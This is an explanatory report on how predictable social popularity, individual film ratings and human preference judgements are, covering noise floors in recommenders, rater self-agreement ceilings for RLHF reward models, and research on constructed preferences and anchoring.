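A failed forecast doesn't prove that there is a limit on prediction. Someone in 1600 who couldn't predict the return of a comet might have concluded that comets were unpredictable. Martin and colleagues accept that new kinds of information or better models could improve on their results, and in slides about the study they ask how anyone could prove a limit at all. Their best $R^2$ was well above the 0.34 that Bakshy and colleagues had reported five years earlier, though on different data.

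Their main evidence for a limit is that forecasts stopped improving as they added information. But this could also happen if the added information mostly overlapped with past success, which the forecasts already used. For instance, users with past success tend to have many followers, so also counting followers adds little. A different kind of information might still improve the forecasts.

The differences between Music Lab's parallel worlds are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on how good anyone's model is. Hofman and colleagues say that finding the theoretical limit on prediction is still an open problem for most complex social systems. Without repeated runs, the best forecast so far gives only a lower bound on how predictable popularity is.

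Some outcomes also look like luck only because the forecaster lacks information. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026) describes earlier work in which data from inside a platform captured ordinary activity but missed sudden surges caused by outside events. A forecaster can add signs of public interest from elsewhere, such as hourly counts of visits to Wikipedia pages. This helps only if the event has already happened. Today's page views can't be used to predict that an old interview with a footballer will spread because of an injury tomorrow.

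### Forecasts in 2026

The Twitter and Facebook results are more than ten years old. Newer models can process text, images and video directly, so they offer a better test of how much content matters.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrend*, built a model that treats popularity as a combination of how attractive a post is and how many people get to see it:

$$\log(1 + \text{engagement}) = \text{attractiveness} + \text{exposure}$$

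The model estimates a post's attractiveness from its images, video and text, and its exposure from information such as the time of posting, the author's recent activity and the popularity of similar earlier posts. The researchers tested the model on posts made after those used for training. They measured how closely the predicted order of popularity matched the real one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The model scored between 0.61 and 0.71 on three collections of images and videos, and 0.89 on a fourth. The previous best score on the fourth was 0.54, but the average squared error fell only from 1.76 to 1.70.

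On 486,000 images, the model scored 0.52 with the content part alone, 0.65 with the exposure part alone and 0.71 with both. So content now helps considerably, though exposure still helps more. But the content part also used the biography and location of the person who posted the image, and the researchers trained it on engagement figures that already reflected exposure. Its "attractiveness" score therefore doesn't isolate the image's own appeal. A photo could score highly because it resembles photos that famous people post.

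In *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026) predicted how many posts discussions on the social network Bluesky and in three Reddit communities would eventually contain. They compared forecasts made before and after seeing the start of each discussion. The table shows the results for their own model, which generally did better than the five older designs they tested.

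| Community | $R^2$ from the opening post alone | $R^2$ after watching | Time watched | Share of all posts already made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.21 | 0.55 | 20 minutes | 23% |
| Reddit, question-and-answer sessions | 0.12 | 0.62 | 1 hour | 27% |
| Reddit, video games | 0.13 | 0.69 | 90 minutes | 14% |
| Reddit, the future | 0.14 | 0.75 | 3 hours | 16% |

*Ex ante* forecasts explained only 12–21% of the variance, and watching a discussion for 20 minutes to three hours raised this to 55–75%. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the final size includes the posts already seen. The researchers also left out discussions that had already finished when they made the forecast, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same discussions. These $R^2$ values aren't comparable with those from the 2016 study, because Sahu and colleagues used a logarithmic scale, on which forecasting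 10 when the answer is 100 is about as bad as forecasting 100 when the answer is 1,000. This keeps a few enormous discussions from dominating the result.

The same model predicted likes from the opening post with an $R^2$ of 0.50 on Bluesky, but only 0.09 to 0.26 on Reddit. Only the Bluesky data included the author's follower count. The platforms differ in many other ways, but the gap fits the finding from Twitter that popularity depends heavily on who posts something.

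Even with observations to work from, Sahu and colleagues generally made larger errors as they forecast further ahead, from 4 hours to 24. In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) suggest asking how far ahead a forecast remains accurate enough to use. For example, if farmers need weather forecasts that are 80% accurate, and forecasts reach that standard only up to ten days ahead, it makes little sense to invest in monthly ones. A system that tracks popularity could use the same test to decide how often to check it again.

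### Language models as forecasters

In tests by Sahu and colleagues on Bluesky, large language models did worse than the purpose-built model on every measure of popularity, even though they had learned from huge amounts of human writing. They did worst when the researchers simply asked for a forecast. Giving them four similar discussions as examples helped, as did training them on the task, but not enough to match the purpose-built model. Sahu and colleagues think the purpose-built model makes more direct use of the timing and structure of replies.

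Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, tested whether language models could recognise popular writing. They collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese website Zhihu. For each test question, they chose four answers of differing popularity and compared the models' rankings with the ranking by votes. Comparing answers to the same question controls for how much attention the question received.

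| Method | Average correlation with the order by votes | Picked the most popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 25% |
| ChatGPT | −0.13 | 14% |
| DeepSeek | −0.08 | 14% |
| Llama | 0.00 | 8% |
| Claude | 0.18 | 16% |
| Predictor trained on scores for logic, emotion and style | 0.36 | 44% |

All four language models picked the most popular answer less often than random guessing would. The trained predictor did much better using only features of the text, so the text contained useful information that the language models failed to use. When Zhang and colleagues asked language models to write more popular answers, the models added evidence and step-by-step explanation, but among the real answers, popularity was more closely associated with emotion and memorable expression.

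Even the trained predictor was far from perfect. Some of its error may be due to luck, and some to missing information, such as how many followers the author had or whether an answer was posted early enough to collect votes.

Votes may also be the wrong thing to predict. Zhang and colleagues asked 100 people to compare answers written by language models with matched real answers from the websites. People preferred the language model's answer in 60% of the pairs, even though they nearly always found the real one more human. The participants compared two answers side by side, whereas a website's users vote on whatever they see.

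## How accurately can one person's preferences be predicted?

A post's popularity depends on luck and attention as well as taste. A recommender system, such as the software that suggests films on a streaming site, has the narrower task of predicting how many stars one person will give one film. Even these predictions can only be so accurate, because people don't always give the same film the same rating twice.

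In 2004, Herlocker and colleagues noticed that film recommenders had almost stopped improving. *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* (Al Jurdi, Bou Abdo and colleagues, 2021) quotes their observation that many new algorithms had an average error of 0.73 stars on a five-star scale, and that all performed about equally well once properly tuned. Herlocker and colleagues speculated that recommenders were approaching a "magic barrier", where the natural variability of people's ratings prevents further progress.

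### Why there is a floor

Said and colleagues worked out the mathematics in 2012. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, write person $u$'s rating of film $i$ as

$$r_{ui} = \mu_{ui} + \varepsilon_{ui}$$

Here $\mu_{ui}$ is the expected rating, the average this person would give if they rated the film many times. The noise $\varepsilon_{ui}$ is whatever moves a particular rating away from that average, such as a bad mood or a careless click, and it has mean zero.

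Suppose a system predicts a rating of $f$. Leaving out the subscripts, and writing $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise, the expected squared error is

$$E[(r-f)^2] = (\mu-f)^2 + 2(\mu-f)\,E[\varepsilon] + E[\varepsilon^2] = (\mu-f)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The middle term disappears because the noise averages zero and the system can't know it in advance. The best possible prediction is therefore $\mu$, which still leaves an error of $\sigma^2$. Averaging over all people and films and taking the square root gives a floor for the root-mean-square error, or RMSE, the usual measure of a recommender's accuracy:

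$$\text{RMSE} \ge \sqrt{\text{average of } \sigma^2}$$

This is the irreducible error introduced at the start of the report, for a forecaster who knows only who is rating and what they are rating.

### Measuring the noise

Nobody can observe $\mu$ directly, but we can estimate the noise by asking people to rate the same films again. Suppose the differences between first and second ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 stars. Each difference contains the noise from two ratings, so if the two are independent,

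$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1 - r_2) = 2\sigma^2, \qquad \sigma = \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.57$$

No predictor can then have an RMSE below about 0.57 stars. Guessing that everyone will repeat their earlier rating gives an RMSE of 0.8, which is worse than the best predictor, $\mu$, because the earlier rating has noise of its own.

According to *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, by Bellogín, Said and de Vries, Hill and colleagues expressed a similar limit as a correlation in 1995. The highest correlation that predictions can have with people's ratings is the square root of the correlation between people's first and second ratings of the same items. If the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.64, the best predictions correlate with the ratings at 0.8.

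These calculations assume that the noise in one rating is independent of the noise in the next. The estimated floor is too low if people remember their first rating and repeat it, and too high if their taste changes between ratings, because the change is counted as noise.

### What the re-rating studies found

Said and colleagues ran their study on Moviepilot, a German film site, in April and May 2011. The site showed people films they had already rated and asked for a new opinion on the same scale, from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. People could skip films but had to rate at least 20. The study collected 6,299 second ratings of 2,329 films from 306 people.

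The floor calculated from these data depends on the formula. With two ratings per film, the procedure that Said and Bellogín describe measures how far each rating is from the average of the two, which is half the gap between them, so a typical gap of 0.8 would give a floor of 0.4. Bellogín and colleagues use the whole gap for the same data, which would give 0.8. The correct figure is 0.57, so a reader has to check the formula before comparing any published floor with a recommender's error.

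In a 2009 study by Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, people rated the same films more than once, and their ratings differed between occasions by a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.56 to 0.82. If the noise in each rating is independent and equally large, dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the noise in a single rating, 0.39 to 0.58, which is a floor on the RMSE of any prediction of that rating.

In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) asked 67 people to rate five trailers five times each, mixing in five others to make earlier answers harder to remember. The rating changed at least once in 213 of the 335 person-trailer pairs. They report a floor on prediction error of 0.73 stars, but this covers only those 213 pairs. Including the other pairs lowers it to 0.58. Their method also slightly underestimates the noise, because it measures the spread around the average of only five ratings.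 Correcting for this raises the floor from 0.58 to about 0.65.

### The Netflix Prize

The best-known attempt to predict individual taste was a competition that Netflix announced in 2006, offering $1 million to anyone who could reduce its recommender's error by 10%. Contestants matched the company's system within a week and were halfway to the target within a month. Progress then slowed, and by late July 2007 the leaders had reduced the error by only 7.8%. The winning system, in 2009, had a root-mean-square error of 0.8567 stars.

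We would expect slow progress near a floor, but nobody can calculate the floor for Netflix's customers because Netflix never published repeated ratings. The table shows how much of the winner's squared error would be noise if those customers had been as inconsistent as the people in other studies.

| Where the noise estimate comes from | Floor | Share of the winner's squared error |
|---|---|---|
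| Film ratings from 2009, lowest value | 0.39 | 21% |
| Film ratings from 2009, highest value | 0.58 | 45% |
| Trailers, all pairs, corrected | 0.65 | 58% |
| Jasberg and Sizov's own estimate for Netflix | 0.67 | 61% |

On any of these estimates, the winner was still well above the floor. Jasberg and Sizov calculate that there was room for about another 20% improvement. The comparison is rough, because the noise in rating a trailer in a survey may differ from the noise in rating a film on Netflix. But it suggests that the contestants' progress slowed mainly because of limits in their methods or data, rather than limits in how predictable people's tastes are.

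The floor also differs from person to person. Said and Bellogín measured how much each Moviepilot user's ratings varied within a genre, and found that users with steadier ratings also tended to be more consistent when they rated a film again (a correlation of about 0.4). When Bellogín and colleagues divided the site's users into a steadier half and a less steady half, a recommender trained on everyone had an RMSE of 20 points out of 100 for the steadier half and 26 for the others. Some of that gap may have nothing to do with noise, since someone who loves some comedies and hates others can be harder to predict than someone who gives every comedy the same score, even if both would repeat their ratings exactly.

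### Choosing between two answers

In RLHF people usually compare two answers instead of giving stars, and here it is easy to mistake someone's agreement with themselves for a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 0.8 each time they are asked. The chance that they make the same choice twice is

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

A system that always predicts A is right 80% of the time. As with the stars, this is more accurate than using the person's own earlier answer as the prediction, because that answer was sometimes something other than A.

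Real datasets mix easy and hard comparisons, and then self-agreement doesn't determine the ceiling exactly. If $s$ is the average self-agreement, and is at least one half, the best possible accuracy lies in the range

$$s \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2s-1}}{2}$$

A self-agreement of 68% puts the best possible accuracy between 68% and 80%. The upper end applies when all comparisons are equally hard, as in the example. The lower end applies when people are certain about some comparisons and toss a coin on the rest. If they are certain about 36% and toss a coin on the other 64%, their self-agreement and the best possible accuracy are both 68%.

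The same range applies to agreement between different people, as long as the system can't identify who is answering. A system that can identify each person can learn their tastes separately, so its accuracy may exceed that range.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) confirmed the point with simulations. Two simulated annotators sorted items into two classes, each following the same probabilities. A simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels and then labelled 100 new items. Agreement was measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.16 between the two annotators and 0.35 between the model and the annotators. Since the two annotators were identical, the result also holds for one annotator who labels everything twice. The model's advantage disappeared in some later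 simulations where the annotators used information that the model lacked.

### How consistent are people who train AI?

Few studies ask the same person to compare the same answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did. Participants compared two chatbot answers to one of their own past questions. Only one of the answers used personal details about them. Ten participants came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons, that gap could be due to chance. The figures may also be too low, because participants could say that the answers were about the same, and a switch to that option seems to have counted as a disagreement.

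The researchers then trained a reward model on the clear preferences, and it predicted 72.8% of them correctly for people who weren't in its training data. A general language model predicted 59.6% correctly, and reward models trained on other data averaged 58.8%. Users' inconsistency can't fully explain these two lower scores, because the comparisons contained much that the other models missed. If self-agreement on clear preferences really is 74%, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is between 74% and 85%.

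*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) treats agreement between raters as a practical upper bound on a model's accuracy, the mistake that Richie and colleagues warn about. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that their model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap to that bound. But 71.4% agreement puts the upper bound between 71% and 83%, so their model could still be as much as 17 points below it.

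In other studies, models agree with people more than people agree with each other. *TaP* (2025) reports this for some language models that compared answers to 300 prompts. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports it for comparisons of research ideas, where people could also declare a tie.

| What people compared | Same person, twice | Different people | Model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers, with or without personal details | 68% | – | 73% (clear preferences only) |
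| Research reports | – | 71% | 66% |
| Answers to 300 prompts | – | Nearly 80% | Up to 90% |
| Research ideas, ties allowed | – | 44% | 64% and 65% |

In the comparison behind the 44% figure, two people chose opposite ideas in only about 10% of cases. Most of the disagreement came from one person seeing a tie where the other had a preference. Except for the 90%, all the model figures in the table fall within the 60–75% range that Lambert and colleagues gave for reward models in 2023, but the tasks are too different to reveal a trend.

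People who disagree with each other can also each be consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of texts were. They agreed only weakly about overall similarity, with a score of 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But when the same pairs came up again after a long delay, in reverse order, each annotator gave much the same ratings as before. The annotators were judging similarity, not stating preferences, but people's tastes could differ in the same stable way. A system that pooled everyone's answers would mistake such differences for noise.

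### Can a system get below the floor?

The floor on prediction error depends on what information the system has. Suppose a person's mood raises their ratings by 0.4 stars half the time and lowers them by 0.4 the other half, and that other influences add noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. The total noise then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2}$, or about 0.57. A system that could detect the person's mood would have a floor of 0.4. The order in which someone rates films, the time of day and the film they saw before might help in the same way, and a website already records most of these.

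Whether a system should use this information depends on its purpose. If someone rates a film badly because they had a headache, a system designed to learn their taste should remove the effect. If they enjoy comedies more when they are tired, the effect is part of their taste, and a good recommender would suggest a comedy after a long day. Both effects count as noise in the equation.

Changes in taste can also make the floor look higher than it is. The first ratings in the Moviepilot study came from people's existing profiles and may have been much older than the second ones, so some of the differences could be real changes of mind. Researchers can't separate change from noise with only two ratings, but they can by comparing ratings repeated after different intervals. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 after a week and 1.0 after a year, the extra variance is 1.0² − 0.8², or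 0.36. That means taste changed by about 0.6 stars over the year, which a system could follow by asking again from time to time.

But the most important way around the floor is to estimate $\mu$, which a system needs in order to serve someone's taste. The floor limits only how well the system can predict their next rating. Averaging $n$ independent ratings reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so with $\sigma = 0.57$, it falls to 0.28 with four ratings and 0.14 with sixteen. The error in predicting the next rating stays at 0.57 or above, however accurately the system estimates $\mu$.

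Comparisons work the same way. If someone prefers A to B with probability 0.8, a single answer favors A 80% of the time, and the majority of five independent answers favors A 94% of the time. Their inconsistency also shows how strongly they prefer A. Under the formula that RLHF uses for comparisons, a probability of 0.8 means that A's score is about 1.4 points higher than B's. If they always chose A, their answers would show only that A was better, not by how much.

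Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) tested averaging in practice. They asked people to rate films again, used the new ratings to clean up the old ones, and found that standard recommenders became significantly more accurate. Since asking everyone to rate everything again is impractical, they also looked at how much a system improves when people repeat only some ratings.

Averaging across people also improves prediction. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed more closely with the majority vote of several human coders than with individual coders. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compared ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, and average preferences in two random halves of the data correlated at about 0.97. As with the songs in Music Lab, a group's average can be very stable even if its members are hard to predict individually.

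None of this removes errors that push in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied people's ratings of how harmful requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of annotators gave ratings 13 points lower on average than the other half, and leaving out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. If carelessness lowered their ratings, collecting more ratings from them would reproduce the error. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings could also be partly an effect of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out many annotators would also flip some close verdicts by chance.

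### What noise means for someone's values

Jasberg and Sizov conclude that "people are not able to tell us what they really mean". This is often true of a single answer, but their method relies on a person's repeated answers scattering around a value that a system can estimate.

The effect of noise also depends on the decision. If the noise is 0.57 stars and follows a bell curve, a film with an expected rating of 4.5 will get a lower rating than one with an expected rating of 2.5 less than 1% of the time. If the expected ratings are 3.6 and 3.4, the order reverses about 40% of the time, but someone who picks the wrong film loses only 0.2 stars. Ordinary noise therefore causes the most mistakes when the options are close and a mistake does little harm. However, even a small difference may be important in decisions that affect millions of people or that nobody can undo.

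A recommender can predict ratings accurately without serving people well. Al Jurdi and colleagues say that Netflix never used the winning algorithm because it had realised that a lower RMSE didn't necessarily mean better recommendations. They also argue that researchers who tried to calculate the magic barrier missed Herlocker and colleagues' main point, that recommenders needed other tests, such as how well they explain their suggestions and how little data they need.

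A low noise floor doesn't prove that someone's answers express their values, since a person who gives every film three stars out of habit has no noise in their ratings. A well-defined average doesn't prove that the person has a taste in films either, because even someone who picks the number of stars at random has an expected rating of 3.

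## When do people make up a preference on the spot?

Researchers who calculate the noise in film ratings assume that each person has an expected rating for each film. According to the theory of constructed preferences, people often have no such value in mind when they are asked a question. They work out an answer from whatever the question brings to their attention, so a different question about the same options can produce a different answer.

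### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, in which Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

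In their first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each of 12 such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each for. If both answers came from the same underlying values, people would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. The table shows the results for six of the pairs, which had no bets in common. The other six gave almost the same results.

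| | Higher price for the safer bet | Higher price for the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one 83% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

Carelessness can't explain the pattern. If half of the students' true preferences favoured each bet and slips caused all the reversals, both kinds of reversal would be equally common, but one made up 42.5% of responses and the other 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic also let the share $p$ of true preferences for the safer bet vary, with separate error rates for choices and prices. To fit the results, $p(1-p)$ would have to be 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. The students weren't indifferent either. Most (65%) never described a preference as "slight",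 and those who reversed their preferences had felt as strongly about their choices as those who didn't.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people use the information differently in the two tasks. Someone setting a price starts with the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. A second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this. The size of the possible loss affected people's choices but not their prices, while the size of the possible win affected their prices but not their choices. In this experiment, people named the most they would pay for each bet instead of a selling price, and reversals were less common.

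In a third experiment, 14 students chose between bets and priced them over three rounds, with reminders of their earlier answers, then played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. They still put the higher price on the riskier bet in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer one. According to an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the safer bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with all his answers.

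This student's answers were fairly consistent when the question stayed the same, so testing him again wouldn't have revealed the problem. But someone could take 150 points from him repeatedly by selling him the riskier bet for 550 points, swapping it for the safer bet he preferred, and buying that back for 400. The researchers interviewed 11 students. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after the researchers explained this kind of trap, and the other two still refused to change anything.

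Experienced gamblers reverse their preferences too. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among customers of a Las Vegas casino, even with bets that lose money on average.

### Answers built from the question

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) concluded from results like these that people build a preference when they need one, rather than consulting a complete ranking of their options. They use whichever considerations seem relevant at the time. For example, they respond differently to a medical treatment with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing.

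Which option people prefer can also depend on whether they judge the options separately or together. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes an experiment about two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. When people judged the candidates separately, they rated the first one higher, presumably because they couldn't tell whether 1,000 jobs was a lot. When they saw both candidates together, they preferred the second.

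AI developers face a similar choice when they collect feedback, between asking people to rate one answer at a time and asking them to compare two. The two methods could favour different answers even if the same people took part and made no careless mistakes. Comparison helped in the case of the candidates because people needed the second job figure to judge the first, but it isn't always the better guide.

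### Prices from a social security number

Ariely and colleagues tested whether a meaningless number could change how much people would pay for ordinary products. They showed 55 business students six items, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number. For each item, they said whether they would buy it for that many dollars, then stated the most they would pay for it. The students had a real chance of having to buy an item at a price they had accepted.

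Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. For the other products, the top fifth offered two to just over three times as much as the bottom fifth. The correlation between digits and offers ranged from 0.32 to 0.52.

However, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and a highly rated wine above a lesser one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination "coherent arbitrariness". They suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices, such as $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle. If someone agrees to pay $25, for whatever reason, they will then put a higher price on a better bottle. Their later answers are consistent with the first because they remember it, and an observer could mistake this consistency for a settled preference.

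The same researchers also paid people to listen to an unpleasant sound. After playing it to them, the researchers asked one group whether they would listen again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50 cents. Over the next nine rounds, the first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60. Both groups asked for more when the sound was longer, but the gap between the groups didn't shrink with experience.

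In another version, groups of six to eight people bid against each other in an auction, with the lowest bidders hearing the sound. The average payment was 8 cents in groups first asked about 10 cents, and 59 cents in groups first asked about a dollar. Bids converged within each group but not between the two conditions. As in Music Lab's parallel worlds, people with the same options reached different outcomes because they started differently, although here the researchers chose the starting points.

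The first number also had more influence than later ones. In another experiment with three different sounds, one group answered questions about 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and another group answered them in reverse. By the last sound, both groups had seen all three numbers, but the group that started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents and the group that started with 90 asked for 63. If people had treated the numbers as information about what the sounds were worth, the order should have made little difference.

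One result suggests that the numbers changed people's prices more than their feelings about the sound. In an experiment that used social security numbers and longer sounds, people with higher numbers demanded more money. Participants then ranked the sound against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, and people with higher numbers didn't rank it as any more annoying.

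A follow-up, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, raises the more radical possibility that people don't always know whether they like or dislike a familiar experience. If that is right, a person's voluntary choice is weak evidence that it will make them better off.

### Weaker effects in later studies

Later researchers had trouble reproducing the large effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product experiment in a laboratory with slightly different goods. When 79 students named selling prices, the six correlations with the random number ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was statistically significant. When 78 others named buying prices, all six correlations were slightly negative. Random numbers had no effect on lottery prices either.

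Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, tested a larger sample of 316 students, who rolled a die to produce the number themselves and then named a selling price for a bottle of wine. Those with higher rolls asked for €6.07 on average and those with lower rolls for €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An apparent failure to replicate isn't always a real one, because a study can miss the usual threshold for significance and still be compatible with an effect as large as the original. Maniadis, Tufano and List reran one of the original experiments and reported that it hadn't replicated. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones.

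Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the number people saw and the price they gave. The correlation was 0.21 for numbers that were openly random, so the number accounted for only about 4% of the variation in prices. The effect was about twice as strong when the number was connected to the product in some way, such as a price someone else had paid. It may be reasonable to take such a number into account.

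*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results on judgements of all kinds and finds a large effect overall, but a smaller or absent one when the numbers are random or people have incentives to be accurate. (Li and colleagues found no clear difference between studies with and without incentives.) The threefold differences in the original experiment are therefore a poor guide to how easily a random number can change what people will pay for familiar goods. But even someone who ignores a random number may have only a vague idea of what a bottle of wine is worth to them. Preference reversals don't depend on random numbers, so the failed replications aren't evidence against them.

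### Answers without opinions

Constructed preferences reflect something people care about, such as the odds or the prize, but in 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers don't reflect any opinion. He had found that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues correlated only weakly, as if many of them had answered at random. Researchers call answers given without an opinion non-attitudes.

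People without an opinion may still answer a survey question because they want to be helpful or don't want to look ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues mention that survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. They add that these made-up answers, called non-attitudes, don't predict what people do or what they think about related issues.

But a weak correlation can have other causes. Suppose 20% of people always give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, split evenly between yes and no, and the other 80% toss a coin each time. Their answers in two rounds will correlate at 0.2. The correlation would be the same if everyone leaned towards either yes or no and gave that answer about 72% of the time. The difference would become obvious only after many rounds. After ten, about 20% of the population with coin-tossers would have given the same answer every time, compared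 with 4% of the population where everyone has a leaning.

John Zaller offered another explanation in 1992, arguing that people hold many considerations about a political issue, some of them conflicting, and answer from whichever come to mind. Someone might support a new road after sitting in traffic and oppose it after paying a tax bill. Their answer changes, but they care about both traffic and taxes. A system could learn how they balance the two by asking on enough different days, if those days are typical.

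Non-attitudes must be more common on some subjects than on others. In the General Social Survey panels, most answers on gender, family and civil liberties looked settled over four years, while answers on government spending were much less consistent.

### Are there preferences before the question?

The economist Charles Plott accepted that people's first answers can be erratic. Under his "discovered preference" hypothesis, people still have preferences, which they learn through practice, incentives and feedback, and their choices then become stable. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a similar defence of standard economics, in which an average person with enough experience has fairly fixed preferences for common goods.

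The evidence for this is mixed. The casino's customers had plenty of practice and still reversed their preferences, and people's prices for listening to unpleasant sounds didn't converge over nine rounds. But people who are paid a small amount to listen for a few minutes have little reason to reflect, and casino customers rarely have to state a price for a bet.

Ioannidis and colleagues let their participants trade the wine with each other and then asked for their prices again. Prices within each trading group had become more alike, and the other traders had a stronger effect in groups of eight than in pairs. Participants may have used each other's bids as a clue to what the wine was worth. The result also fits the idea that experience steadies people's answers, but if participants had only been discovering their own tastes, there is no obvious reason why their prices would have moved closer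 to those of the people they happened to trade with.

Plott's view seems most plausible for choices that people make often and whose results they soon notice, like a taxi driver's choice of route. It seems less plausible for decisions such as whether to have children or how to care for a dying parent, because people make these rarely and can't try the alternative.

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson defended the idea of "inherent preferences", which exist before a person is asked about an option or has even encountered it. Someone who has never tasted an olive may already be disposed to love or hate it. The wording of a question could affect whether they agree to try one, but probably not whether they enjoy it. On this view, researchers who study constructed preferences mostly measure how people answer unfamiliar questions, and overlook the dispositions that affect how people react when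 they experience the option.

The experiments by Ariely and colleagues give Simonson some support, because the random numbers affected the prices people named but not how annoying they found the sound. The students' agreement about the products is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly everyone will say that a highly rated wine is worth more than a lower-rated one, even if they can't taste the difference.

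These views can each be right about different things. A person may have a lasting dislike of loud noises, learn from experience which jobs are too noisy for them, and still have no idea how much money would make up for 30 seconds of noise. A system that asked only about money would get an arbitrary answer from someone with real preferences about noise.

### A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to the ratings that developers use in RLHF. They divide people's answers into four kinds and illustrate them with ratings from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies out of 100. In each example, one person gave different scores to identical exchanges.

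| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example from PRISM | Suggested treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | A judgement based on whatever stood out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution | 14 (32%) |
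| Measurement artefact | A confusing task or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training | 1 (2%) |

The scores for the reply about West may differ because it looked balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. Both are reasonable ways to judge it.

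Repeating a question may not reveal that people understand it differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each could still give the same rating every time. A developer who averaged their ratings would be combining answers to two different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for finding such differences, such as interviewing people about how they understood the question.

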